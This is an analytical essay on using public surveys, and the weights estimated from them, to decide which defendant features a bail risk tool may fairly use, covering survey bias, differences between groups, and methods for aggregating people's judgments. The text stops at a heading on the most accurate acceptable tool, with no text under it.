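A rule can predict people's judgments well with weights that are far from theirs. In his 1979 article *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Dawes reported that he and a colleague had taken statistical models of expert judges and replaced the weights with random ones, keeping only the direction in which each factor counted. On average, the random weights predicted outcomes such as students' grades about as well as the weights taken from the judges. In one comparison, the correlation with actual grades was 0.51 for the random weights and 0.50 for the judges' weights.

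The same thing can happen with verdicts on fairness. Suppose that Carla gives relevance twice as much weight as reliability, and David does the reverse. If the two ratings are on comparable scales and unrelated to each other, Dawes's figures imply that Carla's and David's totals correlate at 0.80. If the ratings also follow a bell curve and each person accepts the half of the features with the highest totals, they will disagree on one feature in five. Yet a single rule with equal weights would match each person's verdicts about 90% of the time. A rule could therefore be 88% accurate even if people differed fourfold in how they trade one property against another.

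The high accuracy suggests that people agree on whether each of the more influential properties counts for or against a feature. If half the respondents had counted relevance against a feature, no single rule could have been so accurate. This agreement is enough to decide easy cases, such as current charges, but not features that are useful and also do some harm.

The direct way to test whether people weigh the properties differently would be to estimate each person's weights separately, but ten verdicts per person are far too few. Dawes reports that a regression may need 15 or 20 observations for every factor before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. For eight properties, that means 120 to 160 verdicts from each respondent. A test that needs fewer verdicts per person would be to fit separate weights for groups of respondents and see whether they predict new answers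 better than the common weights. The regression behind the odds ratios could not reveal such differences, because it allowed for differences in leniency but gave everyone the same weights.

People may not be adding up properties when they judge. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, pointed out that a formula could predict someone's judgments perfectly without revealing how that person reached them. One psychologist in his article explained how he rated people's sociability from a personality test. He looked for patterns, ignored scores near the middle, and considered some scores only in pairs. A model that followed his description correlated with his ratings at 0.88, while a plain weighted sum correlated at 0.91.

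In bail decisions, a respondent might reject any very private information, however useful it was. If the private features in the survey also seemed irrelevant to her, a weighted sum would predict her verdicts well. But it would wrongly predict that she would accept a feature that was both very private and very relevant, because the high relevance would offset the privacy. The two-step proposal is likely to encounter such cases, since it replaces people's ratings with measured values that may combine in ways the respondents never considered.

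### When the verdict comes first

Each respondent in the main survey both rated the features' properties and judged their fairness. Some may have rated a feature irrelevant because they already thought it unfair. The regression would produce the same weights if the ratings had instead led to the verdict.

People adjust their factual beliefs to fit their moral views. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe an experiment in which participants read an essay that argued for or against the death penalty on purely moral grounds, without mentioning its costs or benefits. Those who read the essay against it came to see the death penalty as more immoral. They also came to think that it prevented less crime and led to the execution of more innocent people.

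Moral views also seem to affect judgments about causes and choices. In another study that Liu and colleagues describe, people considered a young driver more responsible for causing an accident if he was rushing home to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was rushing to hide their anniversary present. Similarly, someone who thinks it right to hold drug use against a defendant might rate it as more of a choice and as more of a cause of missed hearings. These experiments show that moral views can change factual ratings, but they don't show how much moral views changed the ratings in the bail survey.

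*Common Method Bias*, by Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), gives a rough idea of how large the bias could be. It reviews 59 meta-analyses, mostly of workplace research. When the same person rated two things, such as a manager's behaviour and the team's performance, the ratings correlated on average 1.6 to 2.5 times as strongly as when different people rated them. Some of that difference may not be bias, since two people may have seen different things. Some researchers consider the problem exaggerated, though Podsakoff and colleagues do not.

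Grgić-Hlača and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and compared the property ratings in the main survey with those from the pilot, which didn't ask about fairness. For each of the 80 combinations of feature and property, they measured how much the two distributions of answers differed. The differences were small, and they concluded that asking about fairness had hardly affected the ratings.

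But the distribution of ratings can stay the same while the link between ratings and verdicts changes. Suppose that 50 people approve of a feature and 50 disapprove. Without a fairness question, half of each group rates the feature's relevance at 6 and the other half at 2, so relevance is unrelated to approval. With the question, everyone who approves answers 6 and everyone who disapproves answers 2. In both cases, 50 people answer 6 and 50 answer 2, so the comparison would show no difference, even though the apparent weight of relevance rose from zero to its maximum. People can also judge fairness without being asked, and then both sets of ratings would contain the same bias.

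This could change decisions. Ben's probability of calling the feature fair rose from 20% to 66% when data replaced his ratings. Suppose half the weight of relevance came from people marking down features they already disliked. The corrected facts would then raise his probability only to 44%, so he would still be more likely than not to call the feature unfair. The court would be using the feature in the name of Ben's moral views, even though Ben would probably reject it after seeing the same evidence.

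Researchers could check for this in several ways:

- **Compare the two question orders.** If relevance has a much larger weight among people who gave their verdict first, the verdict is probably affecting the ratings. The bail survey randomised the order, but the paper does not give separate weights for each order.
- **Ask different people.** One group could rate the properties and another could judge fairness, and researchers could compare the average answers for each feature. Ten features are too few to estimate eight weights. By Dawes's rule of thumb they would need 120 to 160, so the 137 items in the COMPAS questionnaire might be about enough.
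- **Ask at different times.** Podsakoff and colleagues found that this usually lowers correlations, but by less than using different people does.

None of these is as direct as stating the facts in a conjoint survey.

### Whether eight properties are enough

The weights can also be misleading if the list of properties leaves out something people care about. Respondents in the pilot on reasons rarely used the "other" box, and most of what they wrote there fitted one of the eight properties. But they were choosing from a list, and ticking a plausible reason is easier than writing a new one.

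Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, analysed what people say when they aren't given a list. In July 2021, members of a nationwide German panel read descriptions of computer programs that helped make decisions in banking, hiring, criminal justice or unemployment services. They rated how fair it was to decide this way and explained one of their ratings in their own words. Szafran and Bach sorted 3,404 of the answers into 23 reasons, often finding more than one reason in an answer. The table compares the eight most common reasons with the properties in the bail survey.

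| Reason | Times given | Closest property in the bail survey |
|---|---|---|
| Every person is different, so comparing people is wrong | 745 | None |
| Data cannot capture a whole life | 600 | None |
| Only a human should decide about a human | 513 | None |
| A program is useful if a human has the final say | 404 | None |
| The people involved should talk to each other | 388 | None |
| The data may be false or distorted | 252 | Reliability |
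| The data may be out of date | 225 | Reliability, in part |
| The program invades people's privacy | 222 | Privacy |

The comparison makes the list of eight look worse than it is, because the German respondents judged a whole procedure, including who makes the decision, while the bail respondents judged one feature at a time. A preference for human judges is not a property of any feature, so a list of feature properties would not include it.

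Whether information is out of date, by contrast, does depend on the feature. People may think that a conviction from 25 years ago should no longer count, even if it was accurately recorded and resulted from a free choice. As one German respondent wrote, "People can change, too." The bail survey's description of a defendant's criminal history did not include the age of the offences. The age of the information would be a sensible ninth property to add to the survey. Researchers could then test whether it improves predictions of verdicts they had not used to fit the weights.

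The most common German reason, that it is wrong to judge a defendant by what other people did, is harder to account for because it applies to every feature in a statistical tool, and no weight on any property can express that. In the regression, someone who held this view would look less lenient than others. Few of the bail respondents seem to have held it strictly, since almost all of them accepted current charges. But they could not say that each feature was acceptable and the tool as a whole was not. To find out whether any of them thought so, researchers would have to ask about the whole tool as well as its parts.

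## Whether the weights hold for other people and other decisions

The weights from the bail survey describe how some Americans judged one kind of decision. A bank or a hospital could use the same weights only if people weigh a feature's properties in much the same way whatever the decision. One set of weights could represent a whole country only if groups disagree about fairness mainly because they disagree about the facts.

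### Six kinds of decision

In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, Albach (2021) and James Wright repeated the bail survey for six decisions. The decisions were whether to release a defendant on bail, whether child protection staff should investigate a tip, which hospital patients should get extra care to prevent readmission, what to charge for insurance, whether to approve a loan, and who qualifies for unemployment aid. Several were based on real systems, such as a Polish program that classifies unemployed people. Counting pilots and follow-ups, 2,157 crowdworkers took part.

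In the main survey, 485 people each considered one decision. They judged whether eight to ten features were fair to use and rated each feature on the eight properties from the bail survey. The consensus score for fairness was above 0.5 for only 10 of the 56 features, five of which belonged to the loan decision. When people agreed more about a feature's properties, they also tended to agree more about its fairness, with a correlation of 0.72 across features.

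Albach then used logistic regression to predict verdicts from property ratings, leaving out neutral verdicts. To predict verdicts about a given decision, Albach trained some models on answers about that decision and others on answers about a different one.

| Decision | Correct with a rule from the same decision | Correct with a rule from another decision (average of five) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
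| Bail | 82.6% | 81.4% | 1.2 points |
| Child protection | 82.7% | 80.5% | 2.2 points |
| Hospital care | 78.8% | 78.4% | 0.4 points |
| Insurance | 80.5% | 79.6% | 0.9 points |
| Loans | 87.6% | 86.4% | 1.2 points |
| Unemployment aid | 77.7% | 77.4% | 0.3 points |

The borrowed rules did almost as well as the rules in the first column. The comparison slightly favors the borrowed rules, because they were fitted to every answer about the other decision, while the rules in the first column were fitted to only half the answers and tested on the rest. Still, a single rule for all six decisions was right 82.0% of the time, so a rule from the bail survey is a reasonable first guess about verdicts on loans.

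Most of this accuracy came from one property, relevance. A rule that used only the relevance rating often did as well as the rule with all eight properties, and usually did better than any combination of the other seven. Albach found the same in the 2018 bail data.

This makes the borrowed rules weaker evidence that people share moral weights. Suppose relevance settles 80 of 100 verdicts because it is very high or very low, and privacy decides the other 20. A rule that counted privacy in the wrong direction would get those 20 wrong and still be 80% accurate. The survey suggests that relevance matters for all six decisions, but it does not suggest that privacy or a vicious cycle counts equally in each.

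### What respondents mean by "relevant"

Albach suspected that respondents might take "relevant" to mean either that a feature makes decisions more accurate or simply that it is "fair".

Albach ran two more surveys to find out what people had meant by "relevant". In one, 585 people rated whether using a feature "would increase the accuracy" of the decisions, instead of rating its relevance. If "relevant" had meant "accurate", the results should have stayed much the same. If it had meant "fair", the predictions should have become worse.

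The rules with all eight properties became less accurate at predicting verdicts for every decision except hospital care, which suggests that some people in the first survey had read "relevant" as "fair". But the accuracy rating alone still predicted verdicts well, and in most cases better than any combination of the other seven properties. Albach concluded that most respondents had read "relevant" as "accurate".

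The other survey, with 592 people, left out relevance without replacing it. Some respondents might have been expressing most of their opinion through the relevance question and paying less attention to the rest. Without that question, reliability gained weight for every decision except insurance, and causing the outcome gained weight for all six. But the predictions hardly improved, so the other properties could not replace relevance.

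This partly helps the two-step proposal, because researchers can measure accuracy. But even with the word replaced, it is still a problem that the ratings and the verdict come from the same person.

People also object to the use of some information even after learning that it is predictive. *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat 2021) asked a nationally representative sample of 1,095 US adults how fair it was for a car insurer and a lender to use 16 kinds of data each. Respondents read that, according to the companies' statistical analysis, every kind helped to predict insurance claims or unpaid loans. Their ratings still varied much more than we would expect if people cared only about whether a feature had predictive value. For speeding tickets, 75% thought it fair for a car insurer to use them, but only 33% thought it fair for a lender. For credit reports and scores, 68% accepted use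 by a lender and 36% by a car insurer. About three-quarters thought it unfair for a car insurer to use grocery purchases.

The companies did not state how much each kind of data helped, so respondents may have assumed that speeding tickets predicted accidents much better than groceries did. But respondents' written explanations suggest that they also cared whether the link made sense. When they called a feature fair, they mentioned the statistics much less often than a reason for the link, such as that someone who pays other bills on time will probably repay a loan.

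When they called a feature unfair, their main complaint was that it grouped together people who deserved different treatment. Several objected for this reason to charging more for driving at night. One wrote, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer."

By "relevant", respondents may also mean that the link between the feature and the outcome is understandable and morally acceptable. Accuracy data would not measure that. If friends' arrests improved predictions for reasons nobody could explain, a rule that replaced relevance ratings with accuracy gains could approve the feature even though respondents would not. Researchers could ask separately about accuracy and the reason for the link, and estimate a weight for each.

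### Separating facts, weights and leniency

When two groups judge a feature differently, they may disagree about its properties, weigh those properties differently, or differ in how readily they call anything fair. Better data can resolve only the disagreement about what the properties are.

In a simple rule with one property, the gap between the average verdicts of groups C and L is

gap = w_C(p_C − p_L) + (w_C − w_L)p_L + (a_C − a_L)

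Here *p* is a group's average property rating, *w* is its moral weight, and *a* is the constant, which reflects leniency. Suppose that conservatives rate the relevance of friends' arrests at 5 and liberals at 4. Each point of relevance adds 0.8 to a conservative's fairness rating and 0.6 to a liberal's, and the constants are 0.5 and 0.1. The fairness ratings are then 4.5 and 2.5, a gap of 2 points:

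| Source of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Property ratings | 0.8 × (5 − 4) | 0.8 |
| Moral weights | (0.8 − 0.6) × 4 | 0.8 |
| Leniency | 0.5 − 0.1 | 0.4 |

If data show that the feature's relevance is 4.5, conservatives who accept the data will rate its fairness at 4.1 and liberals at 2.8. The gap between them falls to 1.3 points, and further research on friends' arrests will not close it.

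This calculation requires property ratings and verdicts from both groups. The 2018 bail survey collected these along with respondents' politics, so researchers could use it to estimate how much of any political gap comes from each source.

### Race and gender

White people and men made up most of Albach's sample, so their answers could have masked differences in how others reason. Albach therefore repeated the analysis without white respondents and then without men. Most results stayed the same, with two exceptions.

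When white respondents were excluded, neither relevance nor accuracy had a significant weight in the full rules for hospital care. The best single predictor became whether a feature caused the outcome in the survey that asked about accuracy, but remained relevance in the original survey. When men were excluded, accuracy ratings no longer predicted verdicts on insurance as well as relevance ratings had, and neither did any other property.

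These exceptions concern the link between properties and verdicts, so they could mean that groups give the properties different moral weights, which would be bad for the proposal. But each analysis used only about 30 people's answers per survey. With so few people, a weight can lose statistical significance without being smaller. Albach also compared several properties across six domains and three surveys, so some odd results are likely. The hospital result is worth testing again with a larger sample, but it is too uncertain to justify separate weights for white and non-white patients.

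Albach also tested whether age, gender, education, income and ethnicity predicted people's answers about each feature. Only 5 of 504 possible effects on fairness judgments were significant. In four of them, black respondents were more likely than others to call a feature fair: current charges for bail, health history for hospital care, and income and employment for loans. In the fifth, more educated respondents were more likely to accept the use of gender for loans.

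For income and employment, black respondents were also more likely to think that the feature affected whether people repaid their loans, so different beliefs about the facts may explain those verdicts. For the other three features, Albach found no matching difference in property ratings. This is consistent with a difference in weights or leniency, but a strict test on small groups could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings.

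### Political views and experience of bail

Politics seems to matter more. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) asked 329 people in the United States to rate, on a seven-point scale, how fair it is to use each of eight features of defendants, including prior offences, juvenile offences, age, gender and race. The average rating rose by 0.24 with each of the four steps from "very liberal" to "very conservative", so the extremes differed by almost one point.

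Yet people of all political views ranked the features in nearly the same order. They thought current charges and prior offences were fairest to use, juvenile offences less fair, and age, gender and race least fair. This suggests that conservatives differ mainly in being more lenient about using information in general. If so, the two sides would agree on which features to drop first but disagree about how many to drop.

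Leniency cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap varied from feature to feature. Between the political extremes, it was about 0.8 points for the number of prior offences and 1.6 for juvenile misdemeanours. The larger gap could turn a mildly unfair rating into a mildly fair one. Conservatives may think a juvenile record reveals more about an adult's behaviour, or they may object less to holding youthful mistakes against someone.

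Earlier research cited by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that American conservatives are more likely to attribute crime to individual choices, and liberals to social conditions. Conservatives might therefore rate the same features as more volitional, which would be a difference in property ratings. The 2022 survey did not ask about properties, so it cannot test this explanation. Even if the explanation is right, data might not resolve the disagreement, because volitionality is one of the hardest properties to settle with data.

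Ratings of some features also varied with experience. The 48 or so respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. They may have learned something about how courts treat old records, which would make their ratings better informed, and giving everyone else the same information might narrow the gap. Or the hearing, which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues call potentially traumatic, may have changed what they value, as those researchers suspect. People who attend hearings may also differ from others in ways the survey did not record.

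Two smaller differences are less convincing. Men rated the use of race a quarter of a point fairer than others, and white respondents rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.4 points less fair than others. The analysis tested whether ratings of eight features differed by ten personal characteristics, and 80 comparisons would produce about four results this strong by chance.

### Beliefs about who is disadvantaged

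A disagreement that looks moral may come from different beliefs about society. Each participant in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* judged one of several algorithms for hiring or bail. A "fair" algorithm treated similar people alike regardless of group, a "discriminatory" one favoured historically privileged groups, and an "affirmative" one favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination.

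People across the political spectrum and from different racial groups approved of the fair algorithm and largely rejected the discriminatory one, but they disagreed about the affirmative one. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the fair algorithm, while conservatives rated it as poorly as the discriminatory one. In bail decisions, participants divided most clearly by race. Non-white participants liked the affirmative algorithm about as much as the fair one, while white participants disliked it about as much as the discriminatory one.

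The researchers attribute these divisions to differences in whom people consider marginalised. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to name racial minorities, for example, and in the bail experiment white participants were less likely to name them than other participants were. If this explanation is right, the groups may share the principle that an algorithm can help people who face unfair disadvantages, but disagree about who those people are. That would suit the two-step proposal, because data can show which groups employers or courts treat worse.

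But the evidence shows only that both opinions tend to vary with politics or race. Someone might name fewer groups because she already opposes helping them. The evidence would be more convincing if liberals and conservatives who named the same groups gave the affirmative algorithm similar ratings. Reading about past injustice did not change people's ratings, which also counts against a purely factual explanation, though the text named no groups.

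The experiments also differed from the bail survey in that they asked about algorithms that deliberately favour a group. They therefore show that people can disagree about remedies for injustice, but not that people give different weights to the properties of friends' arrests or prior offences.

### Respondents outside the United States

Researchers have tested these ideas mostly on Americans. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of what people think about the fairness of algorithms. Of these, 23 came from the United States, two each from Britain and the Netherlands, and one each from Germany, South Korea and China. Four covered several countries, and five did not name one.

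Albach studied a Polish unemployment aid system by surveying workers on Amazon's crowdwork platform, and compared those workers with the US population. Their answers are poor evidence of what unemployed people in Poland would accept.

In a Dutch survey by Araujo and colleagues, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises, people who knew more about programming and algorithms tended to think automated decisions fairer, and people who worried about their privacy online thought them less fair. As in the American surveys, these differences could come from beliefs about the facts or from moral weights. The worried people may believe that companies collect more information than others realise, or they may mind the same collection more.

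Comparisons between countries are harder because the facts can differ. Suppose police in one country arrest people mainly for serious crimes, and police in another arrest young men in certain neighbourhoods for trivial ones. People in the first country could rate friends' arrests as relevant and people in the second as irrelevant, and both could be right. Researchers who saw only the ratings might conclude that the two countries had different values. Each country should therefore measure the properties for itself, even if it turns out that it can use another country's weights.

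### An experiment that would decide the matter

To learn whether groups have different moral weights, researchers should give every group the same facts. They could use the conjoint design described earlier and recruit enough people to estimate each group's weights separately.

Suppose that liberals and conservatives consider a feature that would produce either one or five extra correct predictions per 100 defendants, with everything else the same. These are three possible results, given as the share who call the feature fair:

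| Liberals, 1 extra correct | Liberals, 5 extra correct | Conservatives, 1 extra correct | Conservatives, 5 extra correct | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% | Any earlier disagreement came from different beliefs about the facts |
| 30% | 60% | 50% | 80% | Conservatives are more lenient, but both groups give accuracy the same weight |
| 45% | 55% | 35% | 75% | Accuracy has four times as much effect on conservatives |

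The two-step proposal would work best with the pattern in the top row. In the middle row, people would still have to agree on how strict to be. In the bottom row, an average weight for accuracy would describe neither group.

The sample would have to be large. With 500 people in each group and one case per person, the margin of error for the difference in how the two groups respond to accuracy would be about 12 percentage points. Researchers could reduce it by giving each person several cases. They should also vary the other properties and include more than one decision, so that the same survey could test whether the weights carry over from bail to loans.

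Researchers would also have to check whether people believe the figures. If conservatives accepted a stated gain of four predictions and liberals assumed the real gain was only two, liberals would respond half as strongly even if both groups valued accuracy equally. After each case, researchers could ask respondents what they think the true figure is and see whether the groups differ.

The experiment on race-blind algorithms by Nyarko and colleagues comes closest to this design. The same information changed the answers of the public, lawyers and computer scientists by similar amounts. That is encouraging, but these groups differ by profession, and the experiment tested only the use of race and gender.

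It also revealed a difference within the groups. When respondents explained in their own words why they preferred an algorithm that ignored race or gender, hardly any mentioned its effects on black or female defendants. The researchers then made them choose between two reasons, that classifying people this way is harmful or that it keeps disadvantaged groups down. A sizeable minority chose the second, and they accounted for much of the change in opinion after respondents read that ignoring race or gender could lead to more detentions. This information seems to have mattered less to many of the others. Researchers could miss such a division if they compare only liberals with conservatives, or lawyers with the public, so they should also look for groups of respondents who react alike whatever their politics or profession.

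## Combining answers that disagree and building the predictor

People's moral weights will differ however well a survey measures them, but a court needs one verdict on each feature. Researchers can combine the answers in several ways, and two reasonable methods can produce opposite verdicts on the same facts.

### Same facts, opposite verdicts

Suppose that a feature has two properties, A and B, and nobody disputes this. Three people add up their own weights for the two properties and call the feature fair if the total is positive:

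| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 3 | −2 | 1 | Fair |
| Farid | −2 | 3 | 1 | Fair |
| Grace | −4 | −4 | −8 | Unfair |
| Average of the three | −1 | −1 | −2 | Unfair |

If the three vote, the court may use the feature. If researchers average the weights and apply the result, it may not.

Averaging people's weights can contradict the majority even when everyone agrees which properties count for a feature and which count against it. Suppose two people give relevance a weight of 3 and the vicious cycle a weight of −2, and one person gives them 1 and −6. Two of the three would accept a feature that scores 1 on both, but its total under the average weights is −1, so it would be rejected.

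Courts with several judges face a similar problem. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes a case in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges might vote like this:

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
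| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for liability while a majority also rejects liability. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. It also arises with Emma, Farid and Grace, since most of them think A counts against the feature and most think B does, yet most call the feature fair.

*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) describes two standard responses. In a *premise-based* procedure, the group votes on each condition and deduces the conclusion, so it finds the defendant liable. In a *conclusion-based* procedure, the group votes only on the conclusion and finds him not liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) describes List and Pettit's earlier proof that no procedure always gives consistent collective judgments while meeting certain minimal conditions, such as treating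 everyone's judgments equally.

Averaging the moral weights resembles the premise-based procedure. It suits the two-step proposal because it gives the court a single rule that a defence lawyer can examine and that researchers can apply to features nobody has voted on. Counting verdicts respects what people concluded, but it leaves the court with no shared reasons to give.

Averaging also lets strong views count for more, which is how Grace outweighs the other two. But yes-or-no answers don't show how strong a view is. If Grace's weights were −0.5 and −0.5, she would give the same verdict on every feature as she does now, but the average would turn positive. In a regression like the one used for the bail survey, people who answer very consistently get large weights, whether or not they care more than others. Researchers who average individual weights should therefore put them on a common scale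 first. Grace would still outweigh the other two if everyone's weights had the same overall size.

### Learning a model of each voter

The best-known attempt to automate this kind of averaging concerns self-driving cars. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose who should die. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of these choices, made by 1,303,778 people, to build a system in four steps:

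1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes, which differ in features such as the number of victims and their age.
2. Estimate from each person's choices how much weight that person gives to each feature.
3. Average everyone's weights into a single model.
4. When a new dilemma arises, use the model to predict how people would rank the options, and apply a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for their type of model, the choice among common voting rules in step 4 does not affect the result, because all of them accept the option that scores highest under the average weights. The averaging in step 3 therefore settles the disagreement. If Emma, Farid and Grace were the voters, it would have overruled the majority before any vote took place.

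Averaging can cancel out individual mistakes if people share the same underlying values and err at random. The argument for it is less convincing when people disagree on principle, because the difference between Grace's weights and Emma's is then not an error to average out.

Noothigattu and colleagues also criticise other researchers' work on kidney donation for using the probability that a random person prefers one patient to another as a measure of how much society benefits from treating each patient. If 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, the young patient's treatment is not necessarily worth nine times as much, because everyone's preference might be slight. The odds ratios in the bail survey need the same caution, since they partly reflect how widely people agree.

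Someone must also decide who counts as a voter. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the Moral Machine data to represent each of 137 countries as one voter with 24 moral weights, so a small country has as much say as a large one. Similarly, if a US state averaged its counties' weights, a rural county would have as much say as a big city, even if most of the state's defendants live in the city.

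### How averaging treats a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging does when a population contains two groups with different values. In their model, everyone in a group has the same weights, both groups' sets of weights have the same overall size, and every kind of case is equally likely. They asked how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

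One might hope that a minority of 30% would win 30% of these disputes. It wins fewer, and its share shrinks as the groups' values move apart. For a minority of that size, their model gives these results:

| Share of all cases on which the groups disagree | Share of those disputes that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One third | 28% |
| One half | 26% |
| Two thirds | 21% |
| Five sixths | 13% |

This minority still does better under averaging than under a vote on each case, because it would lose every vote. It would also lose every dispute if researchers used the median of each weight instead of the average.

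The results get worse if people answer strategically. The minority could exaggerate its views to pull the average towards them, but the majority could exaggerate in the opposite direction and get exactly the average it wanted. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the groups reach a stable position, in which neither would gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed, no stable position exists.

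To exaggerate effectively, people need to know the size of each group and roughly where the average lies. Respondents who answer privately and see no running results will find this hard, at least the first time the survey is run. But if a state announced that it would repeat the survey every few years and use the results in court, campaign groups could tell their members how to answer.

Researchers can pick one person at random and use that person's weights. This gives a minority a chance of deciding in proportion to its size, and it gives nobody a reason to lie. But a state that did this once would use one person's weights in its courts for years. If it drew a new person for each defendant, two people with identical records could get different scores by luck. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can settle deep conflicts of values and suggest adding discussion between the groups.

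They designed their model to expose a weakness, and real groups are more mixed than the groups in it. A state could measure the problem directly by reporting how often the combined rule agrees with each group of respondents, including former detainees and victims of crime.

### Weighing arguments instead of counting people

All these methods weight careless and thoughtful answers equally. Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, tried to give better arguments more weight. They chose 600 posts on which commenters disagreed strongly, all from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

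A language model read each comment and recorded whether it supported four claims about the person who had posted: that this person caused harm, meant to, showed empathy, and apologised. It also rated the comment from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The system used these ratings to give each comment two weights:

weight on harm and intent = (justification + deliberation) × lack of bias

weight on empathy and apology = (ethical principle + fairness) × lack of bias

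A commenter could therefore have a lot of influence on the answer about what happened and little on the answer about the person's character. The weights ranged from 2 to 50, so one excellent comment could count as much as 25 terrible ones. The system then looked for the set of answers with the least total weight against it. Since it allowed any combination of answers, this amounted to a separate weighted vote on each claim.

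A fixed rule turned the four results into a verdict. Someone who caused no unjustified harm was not in the wrong, and someone who caused harm on purpose was in the wrong. If the harm was accidental, the verdict depended on whether the person had shown empathy or apologised.

The system disagreed with Reddit's verdict on 372 of the 600 posts, usually by being stricter. Three reviewers who did not know either verdict looked at 50 posts, and the system's verdicts matched theirs 86% of the time. Reddit's verdict is the one given in the comment with the most votes, though Munir and colleagues describe it as the majority's. The comparison does not show how much the weighting mattered, because an unweighted vote on the four claims, followed by the same fixed rule, might have overturned many of the same verdicts.

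The larger difficulty for the two-step proposal is that Munir and colleagues wrote the moral rule themselves. The commenters mainly supplied claims about what had happened, so the public did the factual step rather than the moral one. The researchers also used a language model to decide which comments showed good ethical reasoning, which is itself a moral judgment.

A narrower version could still be useful for bail. If a respondent's explanation shows that she thought judges must obey the risk score, researchers have a good reason to correct that factual mistake and ask again, without judging her morals.

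### Judging a whole set of features

A risk tool uses many features at once, so someone has to combine people's judgments of individual features into a judgment of the whole tool. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defined a tool's process fairness as the share of people who consider all of its features fair to use, which doesn't require estimating moral weights.

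They asked 200 crowdworkers about the features in records of Florida defendants who had been scored with COMPAS, and another 200 about records of police stops in New York. For each feature, people answered yes or no to three questions:

- Is it fair to use this information?
- Is it fair if it makes the predictions more accurate?
- Is it fair if it makes one group, such as African Americans, more likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk than another?

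Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had put similar questions to 100 crowdworkers for their 2016 paper, which gives the exact percentages who answered "fair":

| Feature | With no further information | If it increases racial disparity | If it improves accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 71% | 92% |
| Degree of the charge | 85% | 69% | 91% |
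| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 61% | 80% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65% | 53% | 71% |
| Other juvenile offences | 63% | 52% | 69% |
| Age | 44% | 32% | 61% |
| Gender | 26% | 24% | 55% |
| Race | 21% | 17% | 42% |

Data then determine which answer applies. The researchers trained a model on each feature alone and measured its gain in accuracy over a model with no features. The feature counted as improving accuracy if that gain was at least 5% of the gain from using all the features. If it did, they used people's answers to the accuracy question. Otherwise, they used the answers to the plain question. They handled disparity separately, in the same way.

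This is the closest any of these studies comes to carrying out the two-step proposal, in which people say in advance how a fact would change their verdict and data then supply the fact.

### An example with ten people

Suppose that ten people, numbered 1 to 10, judge three features:

| Feature | Who calls it fair | Who calls it fair if it improves accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prior arrests | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 |
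| Age | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 |
| Friends' arrests | 4 to 9 | 2 to 9 |

With no information about accuracy, at least six of the ten people accept each feature, but only persons 4, 5 and 6 accept all three. If the court took a separate vote on each feature, it would end up with a tool that seven of them consider unfair. The judges in the contract case had the same problem.

Now add the invented accuracy figures from the earlier example about missed hearings. A model with no features is right 55% of the time and a model with all three is right 67.5% of the time. A feature therefore has to add about 0.6 percentage points on its own to count as improving accuracy. All three do, so the right-hand column applies:

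| Features in the tool | Accuracy | People who accept every feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 100% |
| Friends' arrests | 60% | 80% |
| Age | 60% | 80% |
| Prior arrests | 63% | 90% |
| Age and friends' arrests | 64% | 70% |
| Prior arrests and friends' arrests | 64.5% | 80% |
| Prior arrests and age | 67% | 80% |
| All three | 67.5% | 70% |

A court that wants at least 80% of people to accept every feature should use prior arrests and age. If 70% is enough, it can add friends' arrests and gain half a point of accuracy.

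The result depends on how researchers measure the gain in accuracy. Friends' arrests add 5 points on their own but only 0.5 points to a model that already has prior arrests and age. Under the second measure, friends' arrests would no longer count as improving accuracy, so the plain answers would apply to them and acceptance of the full set would fall from 70% to 50%. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that other reasonable choices gave similar results on their data, but a court should check this for its own tool.

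The definition also counts a person who objects to one feature out of nine the same as a person who objects to all nine. Person 10 rejects prior arrests, so once a tool uses them, developers could add every other feature he dislikes without his objections lowering the score further. Researchers could report the average number of features that people reject alongside the share who accept them all.

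Finally, the method includes no question about a feature that both improves accuracy and increases disparity. Many of the disputed features probably do both. A conjoint survey would show how people weigh one effect against the other, which their answers to the two separate questions do not.

### Finding the most accurate acceptable tool

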